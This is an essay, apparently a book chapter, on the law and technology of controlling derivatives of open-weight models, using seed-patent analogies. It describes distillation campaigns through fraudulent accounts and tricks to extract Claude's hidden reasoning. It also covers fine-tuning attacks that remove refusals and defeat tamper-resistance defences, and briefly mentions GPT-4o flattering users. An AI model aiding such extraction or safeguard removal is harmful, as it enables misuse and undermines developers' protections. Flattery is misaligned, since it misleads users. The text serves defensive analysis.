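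Some laboratories buy access through a reseller, which opens the accounts and accepts the terms. The arrangement was similar in Thomson Reuters's case against Ross, where LegalEase had the Westlaw account and Ross wanted the memos. Thomson Reuters sued Ross for interfering with LegalEase's Westlaw contract as well as for copyright infringement, but the appeal didn't cover the interference claim. An AI company could try the same claim, and a laboratory that pays for thousands of disguised accounts would find it hard to deny knowing about the terms.

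An open-weight releaser can write a distillation clause into its licence, as Google did for the older Gemma models. *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, considers a similar draft clause that would require anyone who distributes a student to use the teacher's licence. One participant compared this to a graphics program that claimed control over every picture drawn with it, which the initiative would not accept as open source. Another replied that the clause covers only one kind of product, and only for people who downloaded the model and accepted the licence. Dev did both, so the clause might bind him. But the same participant doubted that it would deter many people, because users of a hosted copy may never see the licence, and proving which teacher a student learned from is expensive.

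Trade secret law is more promising for a company with a closed model. It allows people to work out how a product behaves by using it, but not to obtain a secret through misrepresentation. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), anyone could look up life insurance quotes on Compulife's website, and a hacker hired by competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. A federal appeals court held that Compulife could still have a claim because of how many quotes the hacker took and how she took them. A laboratory that opens thousands of accounts under false names to collect millions of answers could face the same argument. The claim would be strongest for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which some companies hide from users. Alder's laboratory has published the model, so it has no such secret to protect.

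The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. By that logic, a customer who is entitled to query a model doesn't violate the Act by training a competing model on its answers, even though doing so breaches the contract.

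Returning after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company's access was unauthorised when it kept collecting data after Facebook had told it in writing to stop, and got round Facebook's technical block. Alder's laboratory cannot use the statute against Dev, because the only computer Dev uses is his own.

A US judgment may also be hard to enforce against a company whose staff and assets are in China. Chinese courts protected Douyin's model under unfair competition law, but in that case the rival model's parameters matched Douyin's. A distilled model's parameters usually wouldn't match its teacher's.

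### Discoveries made with somebody else's tool

Biologists argued years ago about who controls knowledge obtained with a patented research tool. Housey Pharmaceuticals had patents on a way to test whether a chemical blocks or activates a particular protein. The user gives the chemical to cells that make a lot of the protein and to cells that make less, then checks whether the two groups respond differently. Housey accused Bayer of using the method abroad and bringing the results into the United States.

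In this dispute, the Federal Circuit limited the import rule to physical goods. It interpreted a product "made by" a patented process to mean a manufactured product, and pointed out that under Housey's reading, a scientist who had learned the results could infringe the patent just by entering the country. A drug that Bayer discovered using the patented method wasn't "made by" that method either, because the method only identified the drug and Bayer would use a different process to produce it.

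In Dev's case, Alder corresponds to the screening method, its answers to the results, and the student to the drug. Even if the laboratory had patented Alder's method of producing answers and Dev had used it abroad without permission, the import rule wouldn't cover the answers. It probably wouldn't cover the student either, because a separate training process produced it.

Some patent owners have tried to claim what is discovered with a tool as well as the tool itself, which is called a **reach-through claim**. The University of Rochester found a way to screen for drugs that block an enzyme involved in inflammation without blocking a related enzyme that protects the stomach. It then patented the treatment of patients with any compound that does this, and sued Searle, Monsanto and Pfizer over the painkiller Celebrex. In 2004 the Federal Circuit held the patent invalid because the university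 hadn't described a single compound that would work. A patent on "any model trained on Alder's answers" would be open to the same objection, because the laboratory can't describe student models that other people haven't built yet.

Contracts have been more successful. Housey offered licences that charged a royalty on drugs its customers discovered, and a trial court allowed this because customers could choose another way to pay. Meta's naming rule for models trained on Llama 4's outputs is a similar reach-through term, though it requires credit instead of money.

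### Anthropic's accusations

The largest known dispute over distillation concerns closed models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, it had accused seven China-based laboratories, including Xiaomi, ThePrint reported.

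| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | What the operators wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, and replies on political topics that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image analysis |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Abilities that could improve its Qwen models |

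Alibaba's alleged campaign used about 25,000 accounts over 45 days, averaging roughly 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer might send that many, so the owner has to look at many accounts together to notice anything. In the February cases, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt. Resellers made detection harder by mixing the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators switched nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours.

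Anthropic says it identified the laboratories through network addresses, reports from other companies and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Even if the laboratories did collect the answers, that doesn't establish how much the answers improved their models.

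The US government repeated the charge on 22 July. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, Claude Fable 5, on a large scale to build Kimi K3. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disputed this.

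Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said there was no evidence for the distillation claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. China responded by calling on the United States to stop politicising technology and trade, according to *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (China Daily, 2026).

### The government's response

In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or be added to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. By mid-October the government had listed nobody for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November it added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, but for suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and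 Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). A separate rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

So the government has restricted chip exports but has not acted directly against distillation. Anthropic argues that a laboratory needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. Export controls also have a practical advantage, since the government can stop a shipment without proving what a model was trained on.

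Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would keep listed Chinese models out of the Defense Department. Zhou reports that it would also exclude models derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. Neither bill had become law by mid-October. The Senate's definition covers distilled models whether or not anyone owns the teacher's answers, which no existing intellectual property right does. But it would apply to American models distilled from Chinese ones, the reverse of what Anthropic complains about.

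No AI company, including Anthropic, appears to have sued over distillation. Henderson and Lemley observed in 2024 that model developers had never tried to enforce their terms beyond suspending some accounts. Doubtful legal claims and foreign defendants are reason enough not to sue. A lawsuit would also force the company to disclose how it detects distillers, and the defendants would no doubt ask about the company's own training data.

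### How much students gain

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model directly compares two ways of improving the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model. After large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program grades the attempts, the model scored 47 per cent on a set of difficult competition mathematics problems. When trained instead on examples from R1, a much larger model, it scored 72.6 per cent. Each distilled model in the paper learned from about 800,000 examples.

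An earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), was less encouraging for distillers. Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found their output competitive with ChatGPT's, but mostly because the models had picked up its style. On tasks that the copied answers didn't cover, the models improved little or not at all. The two results are compatible because distillation works well for a skill that the examples demonstrate thoroughly, but badly for general knowledge.

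The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to train its own small student models, while MiniMax's alleged 13 million are sixteen times the number DeepSeek used. If Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would amount to 0.2 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. Claude's answers could therefore have greatly improved a rival model's coding, but they can't have supplied most of its knowledge.

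Recent reporting suggests that access to American models matters to Chinese laboratories. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, also called Zhipu, missed a November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on more effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI still released an improved version of an older model that month, so its development work had not stopped.

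Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, recounts a report that ByteDance's founder forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted that this would slow progress. Several smaller companies that Anthropic accused of distillation later overtook ByteDance. This is consistent with the view that distillation helps a great deal, but the companies differ in many other ways, and the founder's expectation doesn't show how much the ban actually slowed ByteDance.

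### The charge of inconsistency

AI companies trained their models on other people's writing from the internet, mostly without asking, and now object when others train on their models' outputs. Henderson and Lemley criticize them for this. Anthropic also downloaded books from pirate libraries, which is worse than scraping, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken.

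The judge in that case had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but keeping the pirated copies was not. Distillers can cite the ruling on training, because if a company may train on a copyrighted novel, it is hard to see why a rival may not train on a model's answers, which nobody owns.

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects to companies that open accounts under false names, break terms they accepted and get round a ban on access from China. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) also argues that companies have released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities, which could help people misuse biology or carry out cyberattacks. It gives Zhipu as an example, accusing it of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

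The criticism is strong against any claim to own a model's answers but weaker against the complaint about fraud, since a company's past conduct doesn't entitle others to deceive it. (Many websites that AI companies scraped also had terms against scraping, but few required an account.) The safety argument doesn't depend on ownership. It would apply equally to a model distilled from an open-weight model whose releaser had given everyone permission, so it supports rules about dangerous abilities more than it supports bans on distillation.

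### Making answers less useful for training

The owner of a closed model can also change what distillers receive. The most valuable part is usually the reasoning, because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic tested the effect of replacing the reasoning with summaries by training students on records from Claude Opus 4.8. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, students trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while students trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The 8.6-point reduction is useful, but a student trained on summaries can still program well. Calculating how much of the benefit of distillation the summaries removed would require the same student's score before distillation.

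Distillers responded by trying to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning, and Anthropic added three defences, which 许 describes:

1. **Locked histories.** Accounts that developers open after 31 August 2026 to use the newest models can't edit the record of a conversation, which distillers had done to extract hidden reasoning. Older Claude models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones.
2. **Filters.** A two-stage classifier blocks requests that try to extract reasoning, for example by asking Claude to translate its earlier thoughts into another language or write them between special tags. It wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand.
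3. **Charges.** Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September customers have had to pay for requests that the most accurate filters block.

Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It says early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest 90 to 99 per cent less data. Z.AI's reported delay is some independent evidence of this. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and distillers who moved to another provider's model would also disappear from its figures. It warns that distillers will switch to less protected models unless other providers adopt similar defences.

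The measures also burden honest customers. Some developers had to rewrite software that edited conversation histories. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a business that sends a million requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked and still have to pay for them. Anthropic also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens that distillers would have paid for. A provider that needs the money has a reason to be less strict.

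Another approach is to alter the words themselves. Savani and colleagues (2025) propose a method called antidistillation sampling, which favours tokens that are bad for a student to learn from. If the model gives a token *x* the probability *p(x)*, their method picks it with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p(x)*/*τ* + *λΔ(x)*),

where *τ* controls how random the choice is, *Δ(x)* estimates how much a student would suffer from training on that token, and *λ* sets how much weight this gets. The estimate comes from a small stand-in student, which the software has to run twice for every token. In tests on mathematics problems, students learned much less from these answers than from ordinary ones of similar accuracy. However, a higher *λ* also makes the teacher more likely to get the problem wrong, and paying customers receive those answers too.

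All these measures depend on the owner running the model. Anyone who downloads Alder can read its full reasoning, edit any conversation and ask as many questions as their hardware allows. Antidistillation sampling wouldn't help the laboratory either, because the weights produce only probabilities, and Dev chooses the software that picks each token from them.

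## Building limits into the weights before release

Anyone who runs Alder on their own computer can switch off the laboratory's filters and ignore its terms, so a limit meant to last has to be part of the weights. Seed companies had the same idea, since they wouldn't need to inspect anyone's fields if they sold seed whose harvest wasn't worth replanting. Hybrid seed works this way and has been a commercial success since the 1930s. Sterile seed would have limited replanting more thoroughly, but no company has sold it.

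### Hybrid and sterile seed

To make hybrid maize, a breeder inbreeds two lines until each has two identical copies of nearly every gene, then crosses them. Every seed from the cross gets one copy from each line, so the plants are uniform, and they also yield more than either parent. Seeds harvested from these plants carry a reshuffled mix of the genes. At each gene where the parent lines differed, a plant grown from the harvest has a one-in-two chance of having a copy from each line. For ten such genes, inherited independently, the chance of having a copy from each line at all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

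The replanted field is uneven and its yield drops dramatically, according to *Consequences of the Use of the New Technology* (1999), an expert paper written for the scientific advisers to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Farmers may still replant or breed from the seed, but they must buy new seed to get the full yield.

Hybrids are expensive or impractical in crops that mostly fertilise themselves, such as soybeans, wheat and cotton. For these crops, companies looked to **genetic use restriction technology** (GURT), which builds a switch into the plant's DNA. In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company, received a patent on a version that critics named "Terminator". It adds three genes:

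1. A toxin gene that acts only in the last stage of a seed's development. A piece of blocking DNA keeps it switched off.
2. A gene for an enzyme that can cut out the blocking DNA.
3. A gene for a repressor, a protein that keeps the enzyme gene switched off.

While the company multiplies its stock, the repressor stops the enzyme from cutting out the block, so the seed is fertile. Just before sale, the company treats the seed with a chemical that disables the repressor, and the enzyme cuts out the block. The farmer's crop grows normally because the toxin gene stays inactive until the new seeds are almost ripe, when the toxin kills their embryos. The farmer can sell the grain but can't grow another crop from it.

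The design had a weakness that matters for models too. The enzymes available at the time worked on only 90 to 95 per cent of their targets, and a seed that kept its block would grow into a fertile plant with fertile descendants. If a farmer bought 1,000 treated soybeans and the switch failed in 5 per cent of them, those 50 plants would produce 2,000 fertile beans at 40 beans per plant, twice as many as the farmer had bought. These would be mixed with 38,000 sterile beans, but if the farmer planted them all, only the fertile ones would grow. The expert paper concluded that this version was unlikely to meet commercial standards. A rival design from the company Zeneca made sterility the default, so the breeder had to apply a chemical in every generation to keep the stock fertile.

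Another form of GURT restricts only the valuable trait. The farmer can replant the seed, but the trait either works only after treatment with a chemical the company sells or disappears from the next generation.

Critics worried about poor farmers who depend on saved seed. Sterility would also have overridden the limits that lawmakers put on seed companies' rights. Patents expire, and the breeder's exemption lets rivals breed with a protected variety, but sterile seed would have remained sterile after the patent expired and prevented rivals from breeding with it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Potential impacts of genetic use restriction technologies (GURTs) on agricultural biodiversity* (2002), a study by the UN's food agency, notes that hybrids and seedless fruit had caused little controversy because they offered something in return. People saw GURTs as a restriction with no benefit.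 The agency's ethics panel called sterile seed generally unethical but thought it might be justified to stop modified crops from spreading into wild plants.

In 2000 the treaty's members adopted a decision, reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*, recommending that governments not approve field tests until scientific data justify them, or commercial use until they have assessed the ecological and social effects. A conservation journal's report, *Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (2000), called this a moratorium, and the name has remained in use, although the decision is not binding. The members upheld the decision in 2006, according to the World Rainforest Movement's *UN Convention on Biological Diversity*.

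The largest companies had already backed away from sterile seed before anyone had made it work in a field. AstraZeneca, Zeneca's successor, renounced it in early 1999, according to the campaign group PANNA. Monsanto, which had agreed to buy Delta and Pine Land, followed in October, when its chief executive promised not to commercialise the technology in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* (Shapiro, 1999). He also described all such systems as still conceptual or in development. Graham, in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, attributes the retreat to public pressure, a falling share price, doubtful commercial prospects and, above all, a rebuke from the head of the Rockefeller Foundation. Monsanto later narrowed its promise to food crops, which led Sharratt (2006) to protest on behalf of a campaign against the technology, in *Request for Clarification regarding Terminator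 Technology for non-food crops*.

### Safeguards added by training

No one who releases a model has a working equivalent of sterile seed. A laboratory can try to build in something closer to the trait-level switch, so that the model remains useful but won't, or can't, help with certain things.

The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves in place whatever it knows about the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes such training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that further training can quickly restore. Fay removed Alder's refusals with a few thousand dialogues, though far fewer would have been enough.

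Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. **Tamper resistance** is the degree to which a safeguard survives further training or editing. One approach is to rehearse the attack. During training, the software makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful material, measures how harmful it has become, and then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, it looks for weights *θ* that minimise

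*L(θ) + λ · average of H(a(θ))*,

where *L* is the model's error on ordinary tasks, *a(θ)* is the model after a simulated attack *a*, *H* measures how harmful that attacked model is, and *λ* sets the balance between usefulness and resistance. The average covers only the attacks that the developer thought to simulate. A real attacker may choose another.

Another approach, **unlearning**, tries to erase knowledge from a trained model. In a version called circuit breaking, further training keeps the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) the same as before for harmless text. For harmful text, it pushes them in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that the model's output becomes incoherent.

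*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such methods withstand tampering. It subjected 21 open-weight language models with up to 8 billion weights to nine kinds of attack, including fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data, and interference with the model's activations while it ran. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had defended against tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, the software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is.

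Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so size alone does not protect a model.

Two of the five published defences helped a little. TAR, which trains the model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the defended model answered only 18 per cent of the general knowledge questions correctly, against about 45 per cent for the undefended one, though part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, kept the model's general ability and reduced the harm from benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no real difference against deliberate attacks.

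Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR and CRL, to three models each. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the Llama models' knowledge scores to 7 to 9 per cent, about the score expected from guessing on a ten-option test, and the models still complied with most harmful requests after tampering. SDD (self-degraded defence) is the closest in intent to Terminator seed, because its designers meant malicious fine-tuning to ruin the model's general ability, but its result was within 0.04 of the result with no defence.

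The defences did better against a weak attack. When the attacker could take only 64 training steps and only 2 per cent of the data was harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. That could be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, where it can cap the steps and inspect the data, but Alder's laboratory can't cap the number of steps Fay takes.

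These results are much worse than the ones that inventors of defences usually publish. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap across the field. Papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training or more, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. The inventors may have tested carefully, but a defence that withstands one attack can fail against the same attack with a different setting, and an attacker who fails once can try again.

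### Leaving out the knowledge

All these methods start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to stop a model from learning it. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out material related to biological weapons.

Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of technical terms that another language model compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90 per cent of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier then screens the rest for documents to remove. Running it used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every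 document the word list had caught. These made up 8 to 9 per cent of the total and certainly included a lot of harmless biology.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological threats, chosen so that the answers are not themselves dangerous. Anyone who always picked the longest answer would score 46 per cent on the original test, so the team removed items that other models could answer without seeing the question. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining items, and no better than chance on one version of the test. The team observed no loss in general knowledge, common sense, or school and college biology.

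They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, to try to teach them the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier defences. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text soon undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

The result is impressive by the standards of the field, but the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 at the rental prices used for Quinn and Fay. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much, and that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They think the real obstacle is data. The test questions and papers they used had cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. This seems right for a lone amateur, but once one person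 has posted the data or the retrained model, everyone else can copy it, much as a few fertile beans could restock a field.

The study has other limits:

- **Knowledge in the prompt.** When the team put a paper's abstract in front of a filtered model, the model answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this until the team fine-tuned the model as well. No defence survived the combination.
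- **Behaviour.** Filtering seems to work for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents. It doesn't reliably prevent a model from being abusive or from going along with harmful requests. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate.
- **Scale.** The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and nobody had trained them to hold a conversation. Multiple-choice questions also measure what a model knows, not how much it could help somebody in a laboratory.

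The seriousness of the first limit depends on how much a filtered model can do with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right documents could read them without a model. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that finding them takes expertise, since human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test on large models. If they are right, a filtered model would be less useful to an attacker even with full access to the internet.

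Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, and roughly halved the text it took from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and found no substantial difference in biological skill. This is likely because half of a very large collection is still plenty to learn from. Adding false information didn't help either. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately wrong biology into the training text, the filtered models often did better on the test, perhaps because the fake papers still taught them how biologists write.

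It isn't clear what a laboratory could leave out for cybersecurity, because defending a network requires much the same knowledge as attacking it.

### Why a missing ability is not sterility

Suppose the laboratory releases two versions of Alder, one that could explain how to do something dangerous but is trained to refuse, and one that was never trained on the subject. A casual user gets the same unhelpful reply from both, but the first is easier to tamper with. Fay only has to remove the refusal, which takes little data and no expertise in the subject. To get the same explanation from the second version, she has to supply the subject matter, and if she doesn't know it herself, she can't easily tell whether the model has learned it correctly.

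Missing knowledge also carries over to derivatives more reliably than refusal behaviour does. Quinn's quantised copy of Alder would lack the knowledge too, and Dev's student model couldn't learn it from Alder's answers. Fay's fine-tuning for her game wouldn't restore it by accident. However, Mara could merge Alder with a related model that somebody else had retrained to restore the knowledge, and Dev could distil from a different teacher model.

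Terminator seed would have worked quite differently. It was meant to stop all replanting, whatever the farmer wanted to grow, and would have had no effect on what people did with the grain. Neither version of Alder limits copying at all, and anyone who downloads the ignorant version can teach it more. This makes filtering useless for protecting revenue, which was what sterile seed was for. But it also spares honest users, who can customise the model for almost any purpose, and so avoids the main objection to Terminator. (A fingerprint planted before release doesn't limit copying either, though it may help to identify the copies.)

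### What developers test before release

Testing a model only as released is a poor guide to the harm it could do, because attackers will modify it. OpenAI therefore attacked gpt-oss before publishing it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" danger level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

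Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Their first round of training cut refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity.

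The model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", on nearly all of the company's own biology tests. Extra training in cybersecurity made little difference. Without hints, none of the models completed any simulated network attack, and most failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High", and the company released it.

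On most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned those other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already get elsewhere and overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was. Overstating the advance is safer than understating it. They also warn against relying on comparisons alone, because ten releases that each score two points higher than the last would together add twenty points, even though no single step is big. The reassuring result also applies only to a model from August 2025, and they predicted that even small open models might eventually reach "High".

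Few other developers report anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open language models released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training for tamper resistance or a staged release, and only gpt-oss came with tampering tests. They also examined image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes, and found mention of safe data only for FLUX and Wan. Developers may have safeguards they don't report, but outsiders can't count on those.

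### A checklist for the releaser

The laboratory should decide what result would stop the release before it sees any scores, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain a bad one away. For a model like Alder, the evidence supports these tests:

| What to measure | What should stop the release |
|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities after skilled testers have fine-tuned the model and given it tools and documents | The model reaches a fixed ceiling, such as meaningful help to a novice, even if other open models have reached it too |
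| The same abilities in the best existing open models, fine-tuned with equal effort | Alder is clearly ahead in a dangerous field, unless the laboratory can show that the extra ability is harmless |
| The data, skill and money it takes to undo each safeguard | A plausible attacker could afford it, and the case for release depends on that safeguard |
| Safeguards after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data | Routine customisation removes them; the laboratory should repair them or stop relying on them |
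| General ability with and without the safeguards | The loss is large enough that users would choose an unprotected rival; the laboratory should try another method |

The ceiling in the first row matters most, since a model that stays below it after a serious attack doesn't depend on its safeguards. Testing can't prove that no better attack exists, so the laboratory should leave a margin below the ceiling. Some of OpenAI's scores were uncertain by several percentage points, and a model fails if the range of error includes the ceiling.

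Outside testers should repeat the attacks, because they have often broken defences that looked strong to their inventors. They should have the exact file the laboratory intends to publish. OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which is reasonable if the last changes are small, but a laboratory that makes larger changes needs to test again.

If a model fails a test, the laboratory can still offer it through its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later or not at all. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged access because a hosted model can still be changed. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, it went back to the previous version. It can't do that with the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded, and the model was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

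## Tracing a model back to its parent

Before Alder's laboratory can enforce its licence against a model's maker, it has to show that the model came from Alder. Seed companies similarly had to show that plants came from their patented seed, and they had cheap tests whose results were hard to dispute.

### Testing a field for a trait

The simplest test for Roundup Ready soybeans is to spray a few plants with glyphosate. Ordinary soybeans yellow and die within a week or two, while resistant ones keep growing. A strip test takes only minutes. The investigator crushes a leaf in liquid and dips in a paper strip coated with antibodies, which bind to the resistant enzyme and produce a coloured line.

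A laboratory can also look for the gene itself, using a DNA test that copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times if the sample contains it. If that stretch spans the join between the added gene and the soybean's own DNA, the test identifies a particular insertion, because each insertion is in a different place. This distinguishes the original Roundup Ready soybean from Monsanto's later version, which makes the same enzyme and gives the same result on a test strip.

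A positive result is easy to interpret because ordinary soybeans don't have the gene and won't develop it by chance. Stray pollen or spilled seed can bring the gene into an innocent farmer's field, but it usually ends up only in scattered plants, so it helps to sample many.

Models have no such gene, and two laboratories that train on the same web pages and use the same published design will get similar models even if neither took anything from the other. The tester has to judge whether a resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, which is harder when they can see less of the suspect model.

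### Reading the files

The maker's own disclosure is the easiest evidence to get. Honest uploaders name the parent model in a tag on Hugging Face, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin will leave the tag blank. Makers who don't name the parent sometimes reveal it by accident, as when code in the programming tool Cursor pointed to one of Moonshot's Kimi models.

The next step is to compare the small files that accompany the weights. The configuration lists the number and size of the layers, and the tokenizer determines how the model splits text into tokens. Fay's full fine-tune would normally keep both from Alder, because the weights don't fit another layout and a new tokenizer would require more training. A mismatch therefore makes direct copying less likely, but a match is only weak evidence of it, since developers often reuse popular designs and tokenizers.

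The weights themselves are much better evidence. A tester can take the same table from two models, treat each as one long list of numbers, *u* and *v*, and calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. When Quinn rounded 0.12, −0.32 and 0.70 to 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7, the similarity was still 0.999. Two unrelated tables of 4,096 rows and columns, with weights that average zero, typically score about 1/4,096, or 0.0002, by chance. Even if Mara had mixed just 5 per cent of Alder into an unrelated model with weights of similar size, the result would score about 0.05, some 200 times the typical chance score. This test can be about as convincing as a DNA test for copies, full fine-tunes and merges.

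Someone can disguise a model's weights by reordering its internal units. The model still gives the same answers, but its tables of weights no longer line up with the parent's. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) surveys methods designed to work despite such changes. HuRef compares combinations of weights that reordering does not change. REEF compares the activations that two models compute on the same text, and TensorGuard compares gradients, which describe how each model's weights would change in response to training.

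These methods can still confuse siblings with parents. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B both read images and contain the same Qwen2 language model. Huang and colleagues found that fingerprints designed for text models may treat such a pair as the same model, although neither came from the other. Their method measures how strongly the words in a prompt draw on each part of an image, a connection that each developer trains separately. In tests on 154 models, it reliably detected derivatives, including after fine-tuning and merging.

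Similarity also has no direction. If Alder and another model match, the laboratory needs dated files to show which came first.

Comparing weights is useful to a host, which already has the files that people upload. It doesn't work for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, or for Dev's student, which need not contain any of Alder's weights.

### Questioning a model from outside

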